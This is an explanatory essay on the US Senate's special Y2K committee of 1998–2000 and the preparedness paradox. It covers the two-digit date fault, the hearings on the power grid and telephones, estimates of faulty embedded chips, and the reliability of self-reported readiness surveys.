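# The Senate Y2K committee and the preparedness paradox

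## The date fault and the Senate committee set up to study it

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) was a fault in computers that stored the year as two digits and so could read 2000 as 1900, or reject it. It affected business software and chips inside equipment all over the world. People knew in advance that most failures would come at the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, and governments and companies spent heavily in the second half of the 1990s on finding and fixing the fault. In the United States, a special Senate committee, which sat from April 1998 to February 2000, held 35 hearings on how ready the country was. Little of consequence failed at the rollover. Some people took this as proof that there had never been much danger, others as proof that the repairs had worked, and the disagreement has never been fully settled. The general form of this problem is called the preparedness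 paradox. When preparation keeps the harm small, people tend to conclude that the danger was small. Warnings about artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty, because if safeguards work, there will be little harm to see.

### Why programmers used two digits

Programmers had good reasons to store years as two digits. In the early 1960s, memory for the IBM 7094, a large computer, cost about $1 per byte, roughly the space one character takes. By 1999, $1 bought about a million bytes. These prices come from *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the first of three reports by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Much of the data was entered on punched cards with 80 columns, one character to a column, so a four-digit year used two extra columns for every date. People took the "19" for granted, and banks used to print it on the date line of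 cheques. *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000*, from the White House budget office, similarly compares the two-digit year in computer systems to the way people write 2/2/97 on paper forms.

The programmers knew what would happen when the year reached 00, but they expected their programs to be long gone by then. Senator Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who became the committee's chairman, told the Senate in March 1999 that later programmers had found ways to keep the old programs running and had laid new ones on top of them. As a result, he said, a system could look modern and still have a program from the 1960s at the bottom (Congressional Record, 1999). New software also had to exchange data with old software, and converting between four-digit and two-digit years at every exchange cost money, so two-digit years stayed in use long after memory had become cheap.

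### What goes wrong at 00

For a person born in 1965, a program that stores four-digit years calculates their age in 2000 as 2000 − 1965 = 35. A program that stores only the last two digits calculates it as 00 − 65 = −65.

What happens next depends on the rest of the program. If it accepts negative numbers, it records an age of −65, which anyone who looks will see is absurd. If it checks for impossible ages, it may stop and hold up whatever was waiting behind that record. If the age field has no room for a minus sign, the program stores 65 for a 35-year-old. That is probably the worst outcome, since 65 is a plausible age and nothing looks broken. The Special Committee's first report describes much the same range of outcomes: a crash, an obviously wrong output, or bad data that nobody detects until much later, when users have to correct the accumulated errors while they search for the source.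 The committee also gave 93 and −7 as the answers a faulty program might produce for the seven years between July 1998 and July 2005. But 05 − 98 is −93, which becomes 93 when the sign is dropped, so the −7 looks like a mistake.

Ages, interest and lengths of service all depend on subtraction. In the University Times' *Year 2000* (1996), Peter de Jager, creator of the Year 2000 Internet Information Center website, named comparisons as the other main operation the date fault would disrupt. With two digits, 00 is smaller than 99, so a program comparing dates on either side of the rollover gets their order backwards. White House budget officials said federal computers constantly compared dates to process filings in order of arrival, decide which stock to issue from an inventory, and check that people had applied before a deadline. A claim filed in January 2000 would be placed ahead of every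 claim filed in 1999. A credit card due to expire in 00 would appear to have expired nearly a century earlier, and card systems were having this problem well before the rollover.

A wrong date stamp is a milder fault. The equipment still works because none of its calculations depend on the year, but it prints 1900 at the top of the page. That is a nuisance on a water bill, and it could matter more on a hospital test result if somebody later sorts or searches the records by date.

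Programs that process future dates could fail before 1 January 2000. Cap Gemini, a consultancy, reported that 7% of a group of 128 large American companies had experienced date failures by December 1997, and 37% by March 1998. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because such consultancies were selling repairs and the companies were reporting their own problems, but it seems safe to conclude that failures had begun and were increasing.

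The committee distinguished between business systems and embedded chips. Business systems are the large programs, full of dates, that balance accounts, pay wages and benefits, track stock and bill customers. When one fails, the organisation can't manage its money and records properly, so a company cannot invoice or an agency cannot pay pensions. An embedded chip is a processor built into equipment such as a pump, a lift or a medical device. The committee's examples included cash machines, toll booths, fire detectors, oil pipelines and factory controls. It estimated that only a small share of these chips had the fault, but that could still mean millions of chips, most of them hard to reach or alter.

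The chips also worried people because a failure could hurt someone. By February 1999 engineers had found date faults that needed repair in medical treatment devices, water and electricity controls, airport runway lighting and building security systems. The chips were harder to check than a payroll program, whose text a programmer can read to look for dates. The owner of a valve controller might not know whether the processor sealed inside it kept track of the date at all.

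### How the matter reached the Senate

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, learned of the fault from a friend, the financial analyst John Westergaard. On 13 February 1996 he wrote to the Congressional Research Service, the office in the Library of Congress that answers members' research questions, and asked how serious it was. Richard Nunno, an analyst there, replied that the problem was serious, that fixing it would take much time and money, and that the government and the private sector needed to coordinate their work on it if the country was to avoid major disruption. Moynihan dated the reply to July in a 1996 speech in the Congressional Record, and later to 7 June. In the speech he also said that the reply confirmed the doomsayers' worst fears, which is much stronger than Nunno's wording.

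By then Congress no longer had the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical matters since the 1970s. The office closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. It is unclear whether its staff would have raised the date fault any sooner, but its closure left the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, to supply technical advice.

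On 31 July 1996 Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about what he called the "Year 2000 Time Bomb". In the letter, which he placed in the Congressional Record, he warned of extreme economic consequences during a possible second Clinton term. He wanted a presidential aide, "a general perhaps", to make sure that every federal agency and contractor was ready by 1 January 1999, a year early. When he heard nothing, he introduced S. 2131 on 25 September, a bill to set up a bipartisan national commission. The Congressional Record's *The Chorus Gets Larger and Louder on the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1996) contains his account of the bill. The White House did not take up the idea. Clinton did create a commission on the protection of critical infrastructure, but did not instruct it to study the date fault.

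The House was further along. By January 1999, congressional committees had been holding hearings on the fault for nearly three years (Nunno 1999, *Year 2000 Problem*). The most persistent House member was Representative Steve Horn, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on government management, information and technology. In 1996 he surveyed the federal departments, and the results, in the Congressional Record, were poor. The Department of Transportation did not answer the questions, and NASA did not expect to have a plan until March 1997. Some departments began work on the problem the day after the survey arrived, and the Department of Energy began a week after.

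Horn went on to publish quarterly report cards grading the agencies on their progress. In July 1997 he was urging President Clinton to use the "bully pulpit", according to Washington Technology (1997), and he and Representative Constance Morella doubted that the agencies would finish on time or within the administration's budget.

They made that case at a House hearing on 10 July 1997. The same day, Bennett held his first Senate hearing on the date fault and the banks. Bennett, who ran the subcommittee on financial services and technology, had taken up the subject the year before with encouragement from Alfonse D'Amato, the Banking Committee's chairman. In February and April 1997 the two senators had asked six financial regulators what they were doing about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, sent detailed plans for repair and testing. Other agencies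 showed little more than a general awareness of the problem, and many pointed to guidance that a joint council of banking regulators had issued shortly after the senators first wrote.

Bennett told the Senate in 1999 that, before the hearings, regulators had not been asking banks about the fault during routine safety examinations, and that the regulators' own computers would not have worked in 2000. By Bennett's account, his son-in-law, who worked for a large bank, later remarked that the Federal Reserve's examiners now cared only about the fault. This is a family anecdote, and Bennett had good reason to think well of his own hearings, but it fits the response to Horn's survey, when departments started work within days of having to answer for themselves.

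The subcommittee held eight more hearings on the subject. Senator Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat who attended them, said he had quickly learned that it was not enough for a bank to be ready itself, because it also depended on its suppliers, contractors and customers. The subcommittee had little reach outside finance. It could press public companies through the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules, but the disclosures made in March 1998 were disappointing, and its staff heard in private that many companies would rather pay a fine than see their share price drop. Bennett had written to Clinton in November 1997 to ask for a Y2K "czar", and three months later Clinton created a council under John Koskinen, which covered the executive branch. Bennett and Dodd asked the majority leader, Trent Lott, and the minority leader, Tom Daschle, for a Senate committee that could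 look at the whole problem.

### A committee that could not write laws

Lott and Daschle submitted *S. Res. 208* (U.S. Senate, 1998) on 2 April 1998, and the Senate agreed to it the same day without dissent. The resolution set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem to study the effects of the fault, make findings of fact and recommend action. The committee's scope covered the executive and judicial branches, state governments, and private business in the United States and overseas (Nextgov, *Senate moves to form Year 2000 committee*, 1998). The resolution also fixed the committee's last day as 29 February 2000, a date that carried its own risk because some programs would not recognise 2000 as a leap year.

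The committee had no legislative authority, so unlike an ordinary Senate committee, it could not take up a bill, amend it and send it to the full Senate. Dodd described it to his colleagues as having "no authority to pass any laws or do anything" beyond making an assessment.

The leaders got round this in part by picking senators from committees that had such powers. Bennett was chairman and Dodd vice-chairman. The other Republicans were Jon Kyl of Arizona, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Susan Collins of Maine, and the other Democrats were Moynihan and Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico. Collins used what she learned to hold hearings in the Governmental Affairs Committee, and Kyl did most of the work on a 1998 disclosure law. Ted Stevens of Alaska and Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, were ex officio members. Bennett doubted that the agencies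 would have received billions in emergency money without them. By June 1999 John Edwards of North Carolina had replaced Bingaman, and by the end Richard Lugar of Indiana had replaced Collins.

The committee was small. Government Executive's *Senate Year 2000 Technology Problem Committee at a Glance* (1999) lists fourteen staff, and in March 1999 Bennett and Dodd asked the Senate for another $300,000 to finish the work. It was also unusually free of party quarrels. Moynihan pointed out that it had a chairman and a vice-chairman, whereas almost every Senate committee has a chairman and a "ranking member" from the other party. Harris Miller, president of the Information Technology Association of America, told the magazine that one could have imagined a far more partisan and excitable committee. Miller was hardly a neutral judge, since he represented the computer industry, parts of which were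 earning a great deal from repairs. But the Senate created the committee without opposition, which supports his view.

### Hearings, letters and reports

The committee had no power to legislate, so it had to work by asking questions in public. Bennett told the Senate that the committee had ranked the parts of the economy by how much depended on them, with electric power first, followed by telecommunications, transport, finance, government services and general business. A ranking by readiness gave a different order, with health care in the worst position.

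The hearings followed that plan fairly closely. The first, on 12 June 1998, dealt with utilities and the national power grid. Hearings on banking, health care, telecommunications, transport, pensions, emergency planning, business and water followed before the end of the year. In 1999 the committee held 25 more, on subjects including the food supply, oil imports, emergency telephone lines, chemical plants, schools and Russia. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee's own report, lists them all. Several hearings took place outside Washington, including one in July 1998 at the federal courthouse in lower Manhattan, where Bennett and Moynihan questioned the big international banks. The banks were well advanced in their own preparations but worried about everybody else.

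Between hearings the committee wrote hundreds of letters to companies, trade groups and agencies, asking about their progress and making clear that Congress was watching. The letters tended to reach executives in organizations where the computer department had until then handled the date fault. In its final report the committee called this shift of responsibility to top management a crucial factor in the smooth rollover. The committee was judging its own letters, however, and no one compared the recipients with firms that received none. The General Accounting Office supplied reports, studies and testimony.

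What the committee could find out depended heavily on what organisations chose to tell it. Industry surveys were the most common measure of readiness, and the Special Committee's first report compares them to "letting students grade their own tests". Trade groups kept the results of many surveys from the public and from the committee. Companies withheld information for fear of lawsuits and of losing ground to competitors. In the report's opening letter, dated 24 February 1999, Bennett and Dodd wrote that the committee was among the best-informed bodies in existence but could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, because the data "simply does not exist". Later judgments about the size of the danger have to rely on the same incomplete record.

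The first report covered the sectors one by one and dealt mostly with the United States. The second, subtitled *The 100 Day Report* and dated 22 September 1999, updated the first, added a long analysis of other countries' readiness and reprinted many of the letters. During the committee's work, its leaders helped bring about two laws, one to encourage firms to share information and one to discourage lawsuits. The third report, *Y2K Aftermath*, appeared on 29 February 2000. It lists the failures that reliable sources had reported since the rollover, and in it the committee concluded that the effort and money had been justified.

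The committee disbanded that day, on schedule, which Moynihan remarked on because temporary Senate committees tend to last. The Senate passed a resolution of thanks, printed in the Congressional Record's *Congratulating and Thanking Chairman Robert F. Bennett* (2000). In it, sixty days after the rollover, the senators declared that "the first potential catastrophe of the new century was avoided" due to Bennett and Dodd's leadership and the committee's work.

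## What witnesses warned of and how failures were expected to spread

The committee devoted its first hearing, in June 1998, to electricity because, as Dodd said there, "without electricity nothing else works". The hearing record, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (1998), contains a few unconditional predictions of failure and several admissions that nobody knew what would happen. Most of the other claims predicted what would happen if companies did or did not finish their repairs. Listeners often left out these conditions, and speakers sometimes did too.

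### What the utilities reported

Bennett opened with the results of his staff's survey of ten of the country's largest electric, oil and gas companies, which together served more than 50 million people. He had expected to report good news, but only two of the ten had finished assessing which of their systems might have the date fault. Four could not say how many embedded systems they had. Nine had started a contingency plan, but none had completed one. None felt sure that its suppliers would be ready, yet all ten said they would finish in time.

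Experts had told Bennett's banking subcommittee that a major firm which had not completed its assessment by then could not hope to be ready by January 2000. Bennett said eight of the ten were in serious trouble by that standard. The staff acknowledged that ten firms did not represent the whole industry but thought smaller utilities were probably further behind.

One company with annual revenue of more than $20 billion replied that it had numerous systems and that counting them would not be worth the cost. When Dodd asked the witnesses about this reply, Koskinen, the head of the President's Y2K council, said that a company truly in that state might never finish, but he wondered whether its lawyers had told it to be vague. Charles Siebenthal, who ran the Y2K work at the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for utilities, guessed that a holding company might not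 know what its subsidiaries in twenty countries were doing. Either explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check because the committee had promised the firms anonymity.

Gary Gardner, chief information officer of the American Gas Association, gave much more optimistic figures. In a survey that spring, 93% of 49 gas distribution companies had finished their inventory and assessment, and 90% were very confident of fixing their software by December 1999. Fewer (71%) were confident about their embedded chips. Some of the gap between his 93% and the committee's 20% probably exists because a local gas distributor has less to check than a company that generates power or refines oil. But both surveys relied on self-reporting.

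James Hoecker, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said that most of the available information on Y2K readiness was anecdotal and that his agency had almost no power to make companies assess their systems. Elizabeth Moler, Deputy Secretary of Energy, had asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body formed after the 1965 Northeast blackout, to survey the electricity companies. She expected an interim answer in September 1998 and a full one in July 1999, less than six months before the rollover.

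Shirley Ann Jackson, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was in a stronger position because she could compel answers. Every nuclear plant had to describe its Y2K programme in writing by August 1998 and confirm by July 1999 that it was ready or would be. Her staff would inspect twelve sites. The commission would decide by 30 September 1999 whether to shut any plant down, leaving time to bring in other sources of power.

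### Forecasts for the power grid

Louis Marcoccia, president of MTS/PeopleSource and a consultant to Duke Energy, Washington Gas, and Baltimore Gas and Electric, gave the most alarming testimony. He argued that the real deadline was 31 December 1998, because companies needed a full year-end run of the repaired programs and then all of 1999 to test their connections with other firms. He added that large equipment could take 12 to 18 months to replace, that projects usually ran late, and that any program that calculated a year ahead would fail on 1 January 1999. He said utilities were far from meeting the deadline, so failures would occur and cause major disruptions in the United States and overseas.

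He gave no probability or conditions. His schedule was sensible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A company that misses a deadline for all its important systems may still have repaired the ones it needs to keep operating. Marcoccia more or less granted this when he urged companies to practise triage by choosing what they could finish and accepting losses on the rest.

Siebenthal drew on results from a programme his institute had started in October 1997 for companies to share their tests of embedded systems. The American utilities taking part owned more than 70% of the country's generating capacity. Their tests had mostly turned up nuisances, such as wrong dates on screens and computers that somebody had to restart and set to the new year. The instruments and controllers themselves seemed largely unaffected. He cautioned that most of these were tests of single components, disconnected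 from the plant. Early tests of larger control systems, on which a cascading failure would depend, had given conflicting results.

According to a magazine report Bennett cited, engineers at a generating plant in the Midwest took it off-line and set the clock forward to 1 January 2000. A safety system wrongly detected danger and shut the generator down. When they repeated the test three days later, a different part failed and shut the generator down again.

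Michehl Gent, NERC's president, was certain that companies would not find and fix every fault, and he would not rule out a catastrophic outcome. But grid operators planned for equipment failures every day, and he intended to treat the rollover as one very large contingency.

Bennett gave the only numerical forecast for the whole grid at the hearing. Gent said he was comforted to have read in the press that there was a 40% chance of making it through. Bennett explained that 40% was his estimate of the chance of failure, given 18 months of work ahead, and that he would revise it as information came in. If the rollover came that weekend, he said, the grid would certainly fail. Gent disputed this, because operators in later time zones could learn within an hour from failures further east.

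The 40% figure was one senator's judgment rather than the result of a calculation, and it depended on an unstated amount of repair work. It also fits badly with the tone of his other statements that month. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he believed the US grid would survive but could not say the same of other countries, according to Nextgov's *Senate Y2K czar warns about possible blackouts in Year 2000* (1998). The two views are compatible, since a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of survival, but readers who saw only one of them would get a very different idea of the danger depending on which it was.

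### Telephones

The telephone hearing on 31 July 1998, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Telecommunications and Y2K* (1998), was calmer. Judith List, a vice president at Bellcore, which supplied software and engineering to telephone companies, described how a freephone call travels through the network. The caller's local switch recognises the 800 prefix and looks up the real number in a database. It then passes the call to a long-distance carrier, which hands it to the local carrier at the other end. All these steps use the two telephone numbers, and the date travels with the call mainly for billing.

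The dates that mattered were in the systems that support the network by handling billing, new connections, maintenance and fault reports. List thought a gradual decline in service was more likely than a complete loss of service on 1 January. In one of her examples, a switch raises an alarm, but the technician cannot log in to read it because the system wrongly treats the passwords as expired. Nobody repairs the switch, and it eventually stops working.

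List's firm found that about 75% of voice equipment and close to 100% of network management equipment processed dates. Bennett asked whether the decline could start at any of these points. "Potentially, yes," she said. He answered, "Potentially. So we know that problems are everywhere." But equipment that processes dates does not necessarily fail when a date is wrong, as List had spent most of her testimony explaining.

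She also reported that manufacturers expected 87% of their voice equipment to be ready by the end of 1998 and another 5% by March 1999. A further 5% would never be ready, mostly because the makers had discontinued the products, and phone companies would have to replace or retire any that had the fault. The schedule for data equipment was slightly better. Her company had gathered the figures from manufacturers' questionnaires and websites, and nobody had independently verified them.

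Michael Powell of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had written to more than 200 companies and organisations. All 20 large telephone companies, which together served over 97% of the country's lines, replied. Only 11 of 53 wireless operators did. Of 55 letters to public safety bodies such as police and fire departments, only one got a reply. Powell thought that those who did not reply had often not understood the problem.

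John Edwards spoke for a committee of industry executives that advised the President on emergency telecommunications. He said that no organisation that briefed his group had guaranteed its network would be free of the Y2K fault. He also described a 1997 finding that a widespread outage was unlikely. His committee defined "widespread" as the loss of local and long-distance service for a good part of a business day across at least one region, including a major city. The finding is weak evidence about the rollover because, as Edwards pointed out, it predated the group's work on Y2K and was not directly connected with it.

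The most reassuring witness was Diane Fountaine, deputy manager of the National Communications System, the federal body for emergency telecommunications. She expected "little or no interruption of service" from the major carriers, but her agency was still adding satellite and other links that did not depend on the public network.

Bennett was not persuaded. He quoted earlier testimony from Tanya Bader, a financial adviser, that the people in charge of Y2K work at financial firms said of the reliability of telecommunications, "We do not have a clue." He also read out a complaint from Ron Balls, who chaired a Y2K task force in Britain, that American telephone companies had been slow to answer an international questionnaire.

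### Predictions, conditions and admissions

The main claims fall into three groups according to what the speaker committed to.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Louis Marcoccia, consultant | Utilities will fail and cause major disruptions at home and abroad | Unconditional prediction |
| Diane Fountaine, National Communications System | Little or no interruption from the major telephone carriers | Unconditional prediction |
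| James Rubright, Sonat, a pipeline company | Gas pipelines will stay safe even if digital devices fail | Unconditional prediction |
| Robert Bennett, committee chairman | The grid will certainly fail without more work; a 40% chance of failure after 18 months of it | Conditional forecast |
| John Koskinen, President's Council | Only minor inconvenience, if people work hard and work together | Conditional forecast |
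| Judith List, Bellcore | Calls go through, but service may suffer if faults remain in support systems | Conditional forecast |
| James Hoecker, Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The extent of completed work in the energy industry is largely unknown | Admission of ignorance |
| John Edwards, presidential advisory committee | No organisation can guarantee that it has removed every fault | Admission of ignorance |

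Bennett also belongs in the last group. In June 1998, the month of his 40% estimate, FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quoted him as saying that when people asked whether the world was going to end, he told them he didn't know. Y2K might be "a bump in the road", he said, or it might trigger a major worldwide recession.

Marcoccia and Fountaine reached opposite-sounding conclusions about different industries. Fountaine's claim covered only the largest telephone carriers, and she relied on what the companies had told her agency and its advisers. Marcoccia and Siebenthal disagreed more directly, since both were describing electricity companies. Marcoccia reasoned from schedules, while Siebenthal used test results, which were better evidence of whether equipment would fail, provided that the larger systems behaved like their parts. Siebenthal acknowledged that his results were incomplete on that point.

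### How one failure was expected to cause the next

A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In the sequence that most worried the committee, power failures would cut off telephone service, banks would be unable to move money, and companies would run out of supplies. Power stations needed some of those supplies to keep running, so the shortages could cause more power failures.

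At the Special Committee's power hearing, Lynn Hobbie of Madison Gas and Electric and Cole Price of Wisconsin Public Power showed a computer simulation of a very hot day from the previous summer, when several plants were already out of service and Wisconsin could import little electricity. Price removed a large plant in the south of the state, and the low voltages got worse. He then removed a smaller plant in the north instead, and the simulation ended in a blackout. He explained that electricity can't be stored in the system, so generators have to match demand at every moment, and that a plant's location can matter more than its size.

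The two presenters said they were not Y2K experts, and their model had no date faults. It also left out a real grid's automatic protection, which would have caused rolling brownouts instead of a collapse. Dodd asked whether a failure in New England could spread across the country. Price said operators usually kept an outage local, and that it could cascade if they lost control, but this was unlikely. Gent added that generators in the same grid run in step, so a disturbance in Miami would be felt as much in Manitoba as in Tampa. The Special Committee counted three independent grids in its February 1999 report, so a collapse in one would not have directly pulled down the others.

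Telephone networks need electricity, and about a third of the power industry's controls relied on public telecommunications, according to the Special Committee's February 1999 report. Pipelines and air traffic control also depended on public telecommunications. Power operators who lost telephone service might find it harder to restore electricity. Siebenthal's members had discovered this when they started writing contingency plans, and he was arranging for utilities and telephone companies to meet. NERC had installed its own communications system to connect the 23 centres that monitored the grid.

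Nearly all of the country's financial transactions passed over the public networks, and a payment needs both ends to work. Bennett told List about a conversation with American Express, which was repairing the card readers in shops and its own central computers. He said the company could not be sure that the whole chain worked until the telephone network between them was ready as well. List replied that the network only carries a card's expiry date as a string of bits, so the company could test the two ends right away. Bennett's worry about untested connections was reasonable in general, but this connection was less vulnerable than he thought.

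Finally, failures could spread through suppliers. Koskinen had come to the hearing from a meeting with the finance chiefs of large companies, who were fairly confident in their own systems but worried about everybody else's. Companies had cut their stocks and relied on just-in-time deliveries, and a strike then under way at General Motors showed that one missing part could stop a whole manufacturer. Bennett had visited the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, whose managers had checked the city water supply because the plant couldn't run without it. They had also checked the security system, in case it locked the staff out on New Year's Day. In his written statement, Bennett also asked what would happen to oil-fired power stations if the date fault stopped tankers or foreign oil production.

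Every step in this chain is possible, and some of the dependencies were stronger than the public realised. But there was no estimate of how likely a failure was to pass from one step to the next. No witness at the power hearing presented a model that traced a date fault through telephones, banks and suppliers.

Some safeguards would also interrupt a cascade of failures. Rubright, whose company had interests in more than 14,000 miles of gas pipeline, said that pipelines had mechanical and pneumatic controls that did not use digital devices, and that staff could override automatic controls by hand. Gardner said much the same of local gas networks. Telephone companies had agreements to send traffic through another long-distance carrier if one failed. Nuclear plants had at least two independent outside power supplies, and on-site power to cool the reactor safely if those failed.

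### How many chips had the fault

Estimates of the number of faulty embedded chips fell sharply before the rollover, and the early figures caused much of the alarm. At the June 1998 hearing, Bennett said that estimates of the share of chips that would fail ranged from 2% to 5%. Koskinen used a lower range of 1% to 2%. He said manufacturers shipped roughly 5 billion chips a year, so 100 million of them had "some potential to create difficulty". That total assumes a 2% share, and a 1% share would give 50 million.

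In late 1998 and early 1999, the usual estimate was that 2 to 3% of embedded chips had a Y2K fault. Tests in late 1999 put the share at about 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000. If the world had 50 billion embedded chips, the first figure implies 1 to 1.5 billion faulty chips and the second 500,000. The earlier estimate was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high if the later tests were right.

The mistake may have come partly from counting different things. Bennett described an oil company that had checked a refinery with 90 systems containing microprocessors. Its engineers could find full documentation for 70 of them. Twelve of the 70 had chips that depended on the date, and four of those failed the test. Bennett said any of the four would have shut the refinery down or created a serious safety hazard.

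Four systems out of 70 is nearly 6%, which is higher than the highest estimate Bennett quoted. But a system contains many chips. If each of the 70 had one board like Bennett's, with nine chips, there would be 630 chips, and four bad ones would be 0.6%. With ten such boards in each system, the share drops to 0.06%. So a figure of a few per cent could be about right for systems in a refinery but far too high for chips. Multiplying it by the total number of chips in the world would give an enormous and meaningless number.

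People also used "fail" both for a chip that prints the wrong year and for one that shuts down a generator. Siebenthal's tests had found mostly the first kind, but the refinery shows that the second kind existed too. Its engineers did not know what the chips in the 20 undocumented systems did, and were inclined to replace them all.

The lower estimate would have been more useful earlier, because owners made most of their decisions about embedded chips while the accepted figure was 2 to 3%. Even 500,000 faulty chips could do damage if some were in critical equipment, and finding those required inspection.

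### How small risks add up

The case for worrying about a tiny failure rate rests on a simple formula for the chance that at least one system fails. If a plant has *n* systems that fail independently, each with probability *p*, then each works with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them work is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a plant has 90 systems, as Bennett's refinery did, and each independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^90, or about 84%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

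| Chance that any one system fails | 10 systems | 90 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.09% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a 2% failure rate, a large company is almost certain to have at least one failure. At 0.001%, a company with 1,000 systems has only about a 1% chance of one. Most of the argument about embedded chips was about which failure rate in this table to use.

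The formula assumes that faults are independent, and date faults were not. A company might have 100 controllers of the same model, with a 2% chance that the model has the fault. If each controller had its own independent 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 87%. Because the controllers are identical, the chance of any failure is only 2%, but then all 100 fail at once. The average number of failures is two in both cases, but with independent faults the company would probably have a couple of repairs to make in January, while with a shared fault it would most likely have nothing to do and a small chance of a disaster.

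Shared causes of failure also weaken backup systems. If a nuclear plant has two outside power supplies and each has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.04%, as long as the failures are independent. If both supplies depend on the same regional grid, one event can take out both, and the chance may be close to 2%. Engineers usually rely on backups because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but the date fault could affect many machines at once, at a time known in advance.

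The formula also gives the chance that something fails, which is very different from the chance that the failure matters. Marcoccia blurred this distinction at the power hearing when he said that the connection between the parts of a process makes an organisation run, and that if one part fails, the whole process fails. This is true of a process with no manual override, spare or way around the broken part, but the pipelines and telephone networks that other witnesses described had all of these to some degree.

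Repairs could add faults as well as remove them. At the Special Committee's telephone hearing, Bennett mentioned a statistic that programmers introduce one new error for every 4.5 corrections. List recognised it as a Software Engineering Institute figure for software in general. Several speakers therefore cared more about the time left for testing than about how much code companies had already changed.

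### Emergency services, small firms and other countries

The committee was least confident about organizations with little money or little contact with Washington. Emergency planning was an early worry. In March 1998 Senator Kyl asked Koskinen who was planning for serious disruption, and Koskinen named the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Kyl wrote to FEMA, and in May an official replied that it had not assessed how the fault would affect telephones or electricity and had no contingency plans designed for such failures. By February 1999 FEMA had draft plans, but the Special Committee reported that there was still no national strategy for keeping essential services running. It was particularly worried about whether local communities could provide 911 emergency telephone service.

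List had explained why 911 needed separate attention. The network would deliver an emergency call in much the same way as any other, but the police station or county office that answered it also stamped each call with the date and time. It kept these records for legal reasons and to measure how quickly help arrived. The equipment that stamped the calls was outside the telephone companies' networks. The FCC had received only one reply from 55 public safety bodies, which therefore left a gap in the committee's knowledge.

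Small firms were in a similar position. Senator Collins told List that she was fairly sure large corporations would solve the problem but feared for the small businesses connected to them. In its February report the committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small businesses did not plan to take any action. It added that very small firms might get by with paper until their computers were fixed. This makes the 40% figure less frightening, because a shop with one computer has less to lose than a firm with a factory. Around 1,000 small rural electricity companies were a greater concern, since a failure there would affect everyone they served.

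The committee worried most about other countries. Powell said he was far more concerned about carriers in developing countries than about rural telephone companies in the United States. List thought that foreign telephone networks would work much like American ones, but that power cuts or unpaid staff might stop them. Jackson was arranging for nuclear operators on the Pacific Rim to report what happened, because they would reach 2000 about 12 hours before the United States. She relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency in the case of Eastern Europe's reactors.

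The committee also cited an estimate that Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest suppliers of oil to the United States, were 12 to 18 months behind America in their repairs. Only ten months remained in February 1999, so the estimate, taken literally, meant that both countries would reach the rollover with much of the work undone.

### Who was selling repairs

Some of the best-informed witnesses were also earning money from the date fault. Marcoccia told the Special Committee that in the previous 18 months he had signed up 38 major companies and gone from being in debt to being a multimillionaire. He had a clear interest in persuading utilities that they were late. But he had started work on the problem in 1991, at the New York City Transit Authority, some years before he set up his consultancy, and by his own account most people then thought he was nuts. His financial interest is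 still a good reason to examine his claim that failure was certain, for which he offered no test results.

List may have had an interest in both raising alarm and reassuring people. Her business unit at Bellcore sold Y2K services to telephone companies, banks and power utilities, but Bellcore also supported about 150 software products in telephone networks, and its customers would want to hear that these were safe. Her account of the network was mostly reassuring. Her explanation of how a call is set up deserves more weight than her firm's figures on when other manufacturers would be ready, because it is a technical claim that a competitor could have contradicted.

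The Gartner Group, a research and advisory firm in Connecticut, supplied the estimate for Venezuela and Saudi Arabia and several of the committee's gloomiest figures on health care. Dodd said the firm handled about 98% of the Y2K compliance issues for the Fortune 500. That is hard to take literally, but Gartner was plainly making money from the subject. Its numbers may have been accurate, but the committee often had nothing else to compare them with.

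Witnesses with reassuring news had interests too. Rubright represented the interstate gas pipelines and Gardner the gas distributors, and both had reason to keep customers calm. Rubright also asked Congress to limit companies' liability for Y2K failures, and mentioned an estimate that lawsuits might cost $1 trillion. An industry seeking that protection had reason to present itself as diligent. The most useful testimony came from witnesses who, whatever their interests, described a test or mechanism that others could check.

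### The committee's position in February 1999

In its first report, the Special Committee sought a middle position between people who were storing food for the collapse of society and people who called the problem a hoax meant to sell computer equipment. Borrowing from Mark Twain, it wrote that talk of the death of civilisation "has been greatly exaggerated". But it also wrote that the problem was very real and that organisations had to do more to avert serious disruptions.

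This was a fairly careful conditional forecast. The committee admitted its ignorance in its opening letter, but it also predicted flatly that some disruptions would occur and that some of them might be significant. It had no data suggesting a national social or economic collapse. It thought the situation abroad might be worse.

On electricity, the committee had moved a long way from Bennett's earlier 40% estimate, which he had promised to adjust as information arrived. It now considered a prolonged nationwide blackout unlikely and did not expect the whole grid to fail, although local and regional outages remained a distinct possibility. NERC had reported that only about half of the utilities had finished their remediation by December 1998, but the committee's confidence rested partly on the industry's long experience of storms and blackouts.

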